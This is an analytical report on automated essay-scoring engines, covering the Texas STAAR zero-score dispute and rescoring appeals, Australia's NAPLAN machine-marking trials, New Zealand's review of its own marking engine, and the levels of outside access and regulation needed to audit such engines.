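The gap between a 0 and a 6 is far larger than an ordinary disagreement. A company could have a supervisor review every gap of four points or more on the day it appears and check the engine's other scores from the same hour. Sending essays with low-confidence scores to a human reader might not have helped, because a fault that corrupts a score after the engine has computed it would leave the confidence estimate unchanged.

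David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that he worries most about monitoring over time because "people stop checking." The Texas agency says that if the engine's scores drift too far from human scores, it pauses scoring, refits the engine and rescores the affected answers.

### Did the engine cause the zeros in Texas?

Texas first used the engine on its December 2023 tests. Defender Network, a Houston news outlet, reported that about 70% of English I essays and nearly 80% of English II essays on those tests got a 0, compared with about 25% in spring 2023, when people scored every essay. The agency replied that most students who test in December are retaking a test they failed.

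That explains part of the jump. According to Defender Network, half of the retesters had scored 0 in spring 2023 under human scoring, which leaves a gap of 20 to 30 points. Harder questions, a weaker group of retesters, or the scoring engine could account for the rest. Lewisville's superintendent, Lori Rapp, told The Texas Tribune that her district also saw a "drastic increase" in zeros, although some of its high school students take the test for the first time in December.

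Districts could do little to check the scores. In a March 2024 letter, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), the agency let them make appointments to view essays that had scored 0, but did not let them ask about the scoring or request rescoring during the appointment.

The evidence for spring 2024 is much better because the Texas Education Agency published engine and human scores for the same essays. The 2023 and 2024 rates below come from Defender Network, the Dallas Observer's *Half of Dallas ISD Students Scored Zero on Writing STAAR* and the agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update* (2024). The last three columns come from the agency's spring 2024 report. "Automatic" zeros are those the engine gives without sending the essay to a person, and the last two columns cover the random sample of other essays.

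| Test | Zeros, 2023 (people) | Zeros, 2024 (engine and people) | Automatic zeros, 2024 | Raters' zeros in sample | Engine's zeros in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 42% | 39% | 15.7% | 27% | 26% |
| Grade 5 | 25% | 48% | 7.3% | 47% | 38% |
| Grade 7 | 20% | 27% | 7.2% | 21% | 20% |
| Grade 8 | 23% | 28% | 8.7% | 22% | 19% |
| English I | 25% | 40% | 12.4% | 32% | 28% |
| English II | 25% | 31% | 9.1% | 23% | 21% |

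In every row, raters gave more zeros than the engine did on the same essays. The raters' zeros and the automatic ones together also account for the official rates. In English I, 12.4% of essays got an automatic 0. If raters had scored the other 87.6% and given 32% of them a 0, the total would have been 40.4%, close to the official 40%. The same calculation comes within about three points of the official rate for every test in the table. The engine's scoring of ordinary essays therefore didn't cause the increase.

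The new rubric can't explain the rise between spring 2023 and spring 2024, because the agency's presentation dates the rubric to spring 2023. The agency had told NBC DFW, for *Superintendents question automated grading system*, that the rise came from this rubric, under which an off-topic essay gets a 0 even if its grammar is perfect. The presentation's other explanation, that some essay questions are harder than others, is more plausible, particularly in grade 5, where the rate nearly doubled.

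The comparison can't rule out that the raters became stricter, because the agency refits the engine to each year's human scores. The agency could check this by asking 2024 raters to rescore a sample of essays from 2023. Also, nobody read the essays that automatically received a 0, which made up 10% of all essays, or about 320,000. Nearly half of them had eight words or fewer, and a 0 for those is hard to dispute. Another 126,000 or so were at least 80% copied from the passage or the question. The raters' code for copying covers essays that lack any original writing, so a person might have given some of these a point, and reading a few thousand of them would settle the question.

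A group of school districts challenged the scoring engine in a lawsuit over school ratings. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed a ruling in their favor in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). Andrew Ho, a Harvard education professor who advises Texas on testing and testified for the state, attributed the zeros to a real decline in achievement.

### What rescoring can and can't show

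Parents and districts can ask for a person to rescore a written answer. Requests on the reading tests in Texas rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). The 2024 figure looks too low, because Dallas alone asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, according to *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025). The two counts probably cover different subjects or units.

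In 2026 the reviews raised more than 13,300 reading scores. The engine had given 58% of the original scores and people had given 42%. It is tempting to conclude that the engine makes more mistakes, but that depends on who first scored the 64,489 answers sent for review, which Menchaca's report doesn't give. The same 13,300 corrections could mean any of these things:

| If the engine had first scored this share of the requests | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
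|---|---|---|
| 72%, about its share of all answers in 2024 | 17% | 31% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 45% | 27% | 16% |

Even the true shares of scores that change on a second reading would not show which scorer is more accurate. People are given the borderline answers, whose scores are most likely to change, so human scores could change more often even if people scored more accurately. The agency could compare the two by having experts rescore a random set of answers from both groups, matched on the engine's confidence estimate, without knowing whether a person or the engine scored them first.

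Rescoring also can't lower a score, so it counts only the errors that made a score too low. In the spring 2024 sample, two raters gave about 36% of essays different scores for ideas. If half of those differences go upward, a second person would score about 18% of essays higher than the first did, even with no engine involved. In 2026, about 21% of rescoring requests led to a higher score, which isn't much more. The appeals court similarly said that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

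Chance can't explain the 2025 third-grade results. About 70% of the tests sent for rescoring statewide came back higher. In Dallas, 85% of about 450 did, and nearly 40% of the scores rose by four points or more out of 10. If the engine had been this harsh on third graders in general, the agency's daily comparison with human scores should have revealed it. Perhaps the engine was harsh on one kind of essay that the districts learned to recognize, or the people who first scored the essays were stricter than those who rescored them. The agency could narrow this down by publishing whether the engine or a person first scored the essays that went up.

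Defenders of the system instead cite the share of all written answers whose scores changed, which San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports was less than 0.5% on the reading tests. This share is not an error rate, because the number of requests equaled only about 2% of the 3.2 million tests and nobody rechecked the rest.

People often confuse these appeals with a separate review, in which the agency gave about 27,200 students extra credit in September 2026 for short typed answers, such as a single word or number. Some school ratings rose as a result. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the engine had scored none of these answers.

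### Who pays to appeal

Texas charges $50 for an appeal and waives the fee if the score goes up. A district's testing staff must submit the request, so families can't apply directly. At the 2026 success rate of 21%, about four in five parents who pay for an appeal would lose the $50.

Districts can afford that risk more easily, and they have more to gain, because the state uses the scores to give each school a grade from A to F. Dallas sent in 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 65% came back unchanged. At $50 each, those unchanged tests would have cost the district about $176,000. At one Dallas high school, Thomas Jefferson, rescoring raised the scores on 22 of the 59 tests submitted and turned seven failing English scores into passing ones. The principal, Ben Jones, said parents there, most of them on low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 themselves. In Arlington, 38 schools received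 higher scores in December 2025 after the district appealed, and some moved from an F to a D.

Because an appeal can only raise a score, a district that appeals often will gain an advantage over one that doesn't, even if the original scoring was equally accurate in both. Schools with the money and staff to look for doubtful scores benefit most. A free rescore for any student just below the pass mark would help those with the most at stake, whether or not their district files appeals.

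Massachusetts gives districts preliminary MCAS results and time to report problems before the scores become final. An individual appeal corrects only the score that someone questions, but the teacher's discovery led to a correction for all of the about 1,400 essays, including those from schools that had noticed nothing.

A bill in the Texas Legislature, written to take effect in the 2025–26 school year, proposed telling parents when a machine had graded their child's written answer. If the child failed the test, the parents could ask for a person to rescore the answer for free. The bill would not have helped a student who passed but missed a higher performance level because of the machine's score.

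## Getting access for an outside audit

Texas had engine and human scores for the same essays, so it could test the claim that its engine had caused a jump in zeros, and it published those scores. Outsiders rarely get such data. How much a researcher, reporter or testing official can establish about an engine depends on what the vendor or its customer lets them see.

### Six levels of access

**Marketing text** is public. It shows who owns an engine and what the vendor claims about it, but not whether the claims are true.

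A technical report adds sample sizes, methods and agreement figures. Readers can check the arithmetic and notice gaps, as they can with ACT's report on CRASE5. But the vendor chose the essays, ran the analysis and decided what to publish.

**Submitting essays** lets outsiders design their own tests. Anyone with an account on a practice program can change one thing in an essay and rescore it, and Perelman got top scores for nonsense with only this access. The results apply only to the version on the practice site, and they don't show how often a weakness affects ordinary students.

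In a **blind trial**, the buyer sends the vendor previously unseen essays, withholds the human scores, and then compares them with the engine's scores. This shows how closely the engine matches human raters on the buyer's own students, and on each group of students if the samples are large enough, but not why an essay received its score.

An auditor can use the features and weights to compare what the engine measures with the rubric's criteria, and to trace a score gap between groups to its cause. They don't prove that the engine now in use works as the vendor described.

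A reviewer who has the code and training data can run the engine and inspect the essays it learned from. Even with complete access, the reviewer needs outside evidence, such as course grades, to show that a score reflects writing ability.

The order is only approximate. For someone worried about padding today, US$20 spent on e-rater practice scores may be more useful than ETS's 2006 formula. This is how far outsiders have got with the four engines:

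| Access | PEG | e-rater | CRASE | IntelliMetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical report | 2013 report to Australia, 2017 white paper | Many ETS studies, mostly of older versions | ACT's 2026 report | 2018 white paper with few results |
| Submitting essays | School practice programs | Anyone, for a fee | No public route known | School practice program |
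| Blind trial | Praxis essays, 2012 contest, Australia | 2012 contest | 2012 contest, Australia | GMAT essays, 2012 contest |
| Features and weights | All 30 in 1967, only groups of features since | Ten features in 2006, only types now | Two examples, no weights | Category names |
| Code and training data | Page offered his programs to researchers in the 1960s | None known | None known | None known |

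### Australia's trial of four engines

The best-documented trial by a buyer took place in Australia, where students in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 take the National Assessment Program – Literacy and Numeracy (NAPLAN). People mark about 900,000 pieces of writing for it each year. According to an ABC fact file, *Can a computer mark NAPLAN essays better than a teacher?* (2017), machine scoring was expected to cut the wait for results from three months to three weeks.

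ACARA, which runs the tests, engaged four vendors from the 2012 contest to score the same essays. The engines were Project Essay Grade (PEG), Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor, CRASE (then owned by Pacific Metrics) and MetaMetrics's Lexile Writing Analyser, which rates the complexity of any text and needs no training on the prompt.

Students had typed 1,353 persuasive essays on one prompt, and two groups of markers had scored each essay on ten criteria, including audience and spelling. The vendors received 1,014 essays with both sets of scores, then scored the other 339 without seeing the markers' scores. ACARA published the results under the labels AES 1 to AES 4. The averages below come from ACARA's figures for each criterion.

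| Scorer | Average correlation with marker 1 | Average correlation with marker 2 | QWK with marker 1, total score | QWK with marker 2, total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other marker | .78 | .78 | .79 | .79 |
| AES 1 | .76 | .79 | .74 | .72 |
| AES 2 | .79 | .79 | .76 | .77 |
| AES 3 | .75 | .76 | .77 | .75 |
| AES 4 | .81 | .81 | .73 | .82 |

The design avoided the main flaw Perelman found in the 2012 contest, because ACARA measured the engines and the second marker against the same person's scores. On single criteria, the engines did about as well as a marker. On the total score, seven of the eight engine figures are slightly below the markers' .79.

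ACARA concluded that every engine had reached the markers' level on every criterion and that none of the differences was statistically significant, but its own table has an exception. On punctuation, AES 1 correlated with marker 1 at .64 (confidence interval .58 to .70), while the two markers correlated at .77 (.71 to .81), and those intervals don't overlap. ACARA also doesn't explain why the intervals for the total scores are about three times as wide as those for single criteria, roughly the width a sample of 50 essays would produce.

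Pooling four school years also made high correlations easier to reach. The average essay length rose from 118 words in Year 3 to 371 in Year 9, and the median score rose from 19.2 to 33.3. A program that counted words would have separated the youngest writers from the oldest, and ACARA did not report how well such a program would have performed.

### The follow-up with CRASE

ACARA continued with CRASE alone. Lazendic and colleagues used 6,466 essays on four prompts from 2015, drawn from schools across the country, and 5,208 on eight prompts from a 2016 field trial. The essays included stories as well as persuasive writing. CRASE was trained on about a third of the 2015 essays, its developers validated the models on another third, and the last third was used for the blind test.

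Lazendic and colleagues applied three limits to each of the ten criteria on each of the 12 prompts, making 120 comparisons per limit. CRASE met the limit on average scores in 117 comparisons, the limit on QWK in 113, and the limit on exact agreement, which allowed it to fall five percentage points short of the markers, in 104. They count 11 of the prompts as successes, though only three met every limit on every criterion. The markers also had trouble with the prompt they count as a failure, which was a narrative one.

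ACARA also altered existing essays to make 84 new ones, 46 of them designed to get a higher score than they deserved. CRASE raised its score on 11 of the 46. Expert markers also raised their scores on five of those 11, so the other six gains, or 13% of the 46 attempts, looked undeserved. One trick that worked was repeating paragraphs in a short, good essay. The test was lenient because the researchers ignored changes of up to four points in the total score and had put some of the altered essays in the set that trained the engine.

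Other parts of the study needed an independent check. Lazendic and colleagues say that a correlation of .86 between markers explains 93% of the variance, but squaring .86 gives 74%. Pacific Metrics carried out most of the statistical analyses of its own engine. The samples were also too small to compare groups of students.

ACARA had more access to CRASE than the public did, since it could analyze the values of the 26 features the engine then used. It found that five underlying dimensions accounted for most of the variation among them, but it did not name the features because their description was "intellectual property and commercially confidential information".

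### The review and the ministers' decision

Perelman writes in *Reports and media coverage* that the New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union that opposed machine marking, asked him to respond to ACARA's first study. In his October 2017 review, he argued that the study could not justify any use of a scoring engine on NAPLAN, even beside a human marker.

Perelman's best objections concern the study's design. ACARA used a convenience sample on one prompt, although students now got different prompts in different years. It let each vendor choose which statistics to report. The Lexile engine apparently did well on "ideas" without knowing the question, which should have made ACARA doubt that the figure measured ideas. The review also wrongly puts about 110 test essays in each of the four school years, when the average is 85.

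Perelman wrote that ACARA had never undertaken the larger studies it promised, but by then ACARA had already collected the essays for them. The CRASE research addressed his complaints about the single prompt, the school years and the missing stories, but not his demands for evidence on linguistic groups or for independent investigators on the research team.

The Border Mail reported that Rob Stokes, the New South Wales education minister, called it "preposterous" to suggest that machines could do better than people. In December 2017 Australia's education ministers decided not to use automated scoring for NAPLAN writing, according to a statement quoted in the NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018). They did not rule out a change if further research supported one.

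The plan that governments rejected was cautious. According to iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans*, a person and an engine would both have marked each essay at first, and a senior marker would have settled differences. ACARA still called machine scoring potentially viable and said the decision was meant to "allay" concerns. People still do the marking, and VCAA's *Writing marker information* invites applications to mark about 300,000 scripts in Victoria in 2027.

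A buyer who repeats the trial could fix most of its faults at little cost. The contract can require every vendor to report the same statistics under its own name, and it can assign the analysis to someone else. The buyer can also use word count as a baseline and keep altered essays out of the training set.

### Refusals and conditions

ACARA could set terms because it was a possible customer, but critics can't. Perelman quotes a Pearson vice president who in 2012 refused a reporter's request to let Perelman test the Intelligent Essay Assessor: "He wants to show why it doesn't work." Perelman adds that vendors other than ETS no longer give academic researchers access, which is why his examples come from ETS's e-rater.

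Pearson's reason is understandable, since a critic who submits hundreds of essays can publish only the five worst results. But the two sides can address that risk by agreeing on the essays beforehand and having the tester publish every score. When a vendor refuses access, the public has only the tests run by the vendor or its customers.

Vendors that do take part also attach conditions. According to Perelman, the agreement behind the 2012 contest barred the organizers from any statistical test comparing engine and human scores. Shermis mentioned only a ban on regression analysis. Either version prevented the organizers from checking how much essay length could explain each engine's scores. A buyer should read the restrictions on analysis and publication before signing, because they may matter more than the number of essays.

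### A reviewer with the code

New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, built its own neural engine to help mark the writing test that counts toward the country's main school qualification. Outside reviewers had the highest level of access to the engine, and NZQA published their reviews on its page *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. The engine is not commercial, so there was no vendor to object.

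For ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), reviewers from a technology firm received an archive of the code and 38,689 scored records, and held two workshops with the developers. They judged the engine sound but listed 19 problems, mostly with documentation. The authority could not show which entry in an online programming competition the engine drew on, or how much of the engine came from it.

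The authority received snapshots that the testing system saved every 30 seconds to five minutes, not students' final answers. It reconstructed each answer from these snapshots, without data to confirm which version the student meant to submit. People and the engine marked the same reconstructed text, so agreement figures could not reveal whether it was the right version.

In a separate statistical review, *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, Dong and Darr (2026) compared the engine's scores with those of people who had marked 32,406 answers without seeing the engine's scores. QWK for the total score was .872. Dong and Darr warn that the answers were deliberately selected to include those with low engine confidence, those near the pass mark, and some with very low or very high scores. Hard cases tend to lower QWK and extreme scores tend to raise it, so the QWK for all answers could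 be higher or lower than .872.

The reviewers have some conflict of interest because their employer, the New Zealand Council for Educational Research, has a portal for schools that offers automated marking developed with Vantage, the owner of IntelliMetric (School News, 2025).

Public bodies also have to answer questions that a company can ignore. Under New Zealand's Official Information Act, one person asked NZQA which model it used, how accurate it was and how it guarded against prompt injection. In the United States, an auditor can sometimes obtain a vendor's reports through a public records request to a state agency, though agencies often withhold trade secrets.

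### The case for secrecy

Vendors give two main reasons for keeping features and weights private: competitors would copy them, and coaches would teach to them.

The risk of copying by rivals is a stronger reason to withhold code than descriptions. A rival with PEG's code and training essays could copy years of work, but a rival with only a list of features would still have to write the programs that compute them. ETS published e-rater's formula in 2006, and the GRE still uses e-rater twenty years later.

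Some scoring features are hard to audit for reasons other than secrecy. In its report to ACARA, Measurement Incorporated described "implicit" features that PEG derives from sequences of letters, words and parts of speech. The software adds them to the scoring model "without us ever seeing them", and many are too complex for anyone to inspect. The company considers this a strength because the engine isn't limited to patterns its researchers thought of.

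The same report shows how much a partial disclosure can reveal. Measurement Incorporated listed the groups of ordinary features that PEG uses for each NAPLAN criterion, but not their weights. For "audience", which covers the writer's ability to engage and persuade a reader, the list includes the length of the response and its paragraphs. For "text structure", it includes grammar errors. Teachers can use this list to see which scores to question, and it reveals little to coaches, most of whom already assume that length counts.

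Knowing which features an engine scores has helped people who set out to fool it, such as the writers in ETS's 2001 study and the students who built BABEL. Coaches also read what is published about scoring, since test-preparation sites share the TOEFL weights.

There is much less evidence about ordinary test-takers. ETS found passages memorized through coaching in essays from mainland China, but no evidence links them to the published formula, and students also memorize passages for tests that only people mark. No study has compared scores before and after a vendor published its features.

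Keeping an engine's features secret does little to protect it from gaming. Perelman's team designed BABEL around e-rater, yet at least one BABEL essay also got a high score from IntelliMetric, whose features Vantage has never published. Engines trained on similar human scores tend to reward similar writing, so a trick that works on an engine with published features is worth trying on one whose features are secret.

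The risk of coaching is therefore a fair reason to keep exact weights from the public while a test is running, but not to withhold them from a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement or to hide the names of the features.

### What the rules require

Professional guidance in the United States takes nearly the same position. Three associations of researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last issued in 2014. Standard 3.8 calls for evidence that scores on written answers are valid for each relevant group of test-takers. Standard 4.19 calls on developers who score complex answers by algorithm to document the characteristics of answers at each score level, along with the theory and evidence behind the algorithm.

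The comment on Standard 4.19 acknowledges that developers rarely reveal scoring rules and that full disclosure could invite coaching. It calls for a description of the algorithm's general characteristics instead, and suggests a review by independent experts under a nondisclosure agreement. A vendor can therefore follow the guidance and still keep its feature list private. Because the review is optional, a buyer should ask each vendor whether it has ever had one, who did it, and whether the buyer may read it.

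The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that classes systems as high-risk if they evaluate learning outcomes or decide admission to education. Providers of these systems must keep technical documentation, manage the quality of training data, allow human oversight, and tell the organizations that use the system how accurate it is. Regulators can demand the training data, and the source code if other testing is not enough. The Act does not give researchers or parents this access, though a person affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation.

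An engine that only checks a human score might not count as high-risk, since the Act exempts some systems that look for deviations from earlier human decisions. The 2024 text applied the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so a testing body should confirm the date in the current text. It can also write the same duties into a contract before the law applies them.

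American state legislation has focused more on notice and appeals than on access to scoring engines. The Texas bill on machine grading, for example, would not have given anyone such access. Colorado's 2024 AI law covers decisions about access to education, which might include those based on a placement test, but legislators postponed its effective date in 2025.

### Data and tools anyone can use

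An outsider can prepare for an audit without a vendor's cooperation. The organizers of the 2012 contest released thousands of its essays with human scores, and the PERSUADE 2.0 collection is also public. EASE, one of the engines that Perelman fooled, is open source, so a beginner can run it and change the code to see how the scores change.

ETS keeps e-rater closed but offers a free program, RSMTool (Rater Scoring Modeling Tool), for evaluating engines like it. RSMTool takes a table of feature values and human scores, fits a scoring model, and produces a report on agreement, differences between groups and the behavior of each feature. Its RSMEval component needs only the engine's scores and the human scores, so it works on an engine whose features are secret.

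A school district could have two teachers score 300 of its students' essays, run the same essays through the engine it is considering buying, and load all the scores into RSMEval. If it adds a column for word count, it can also compare the engine with scoring by length alone.
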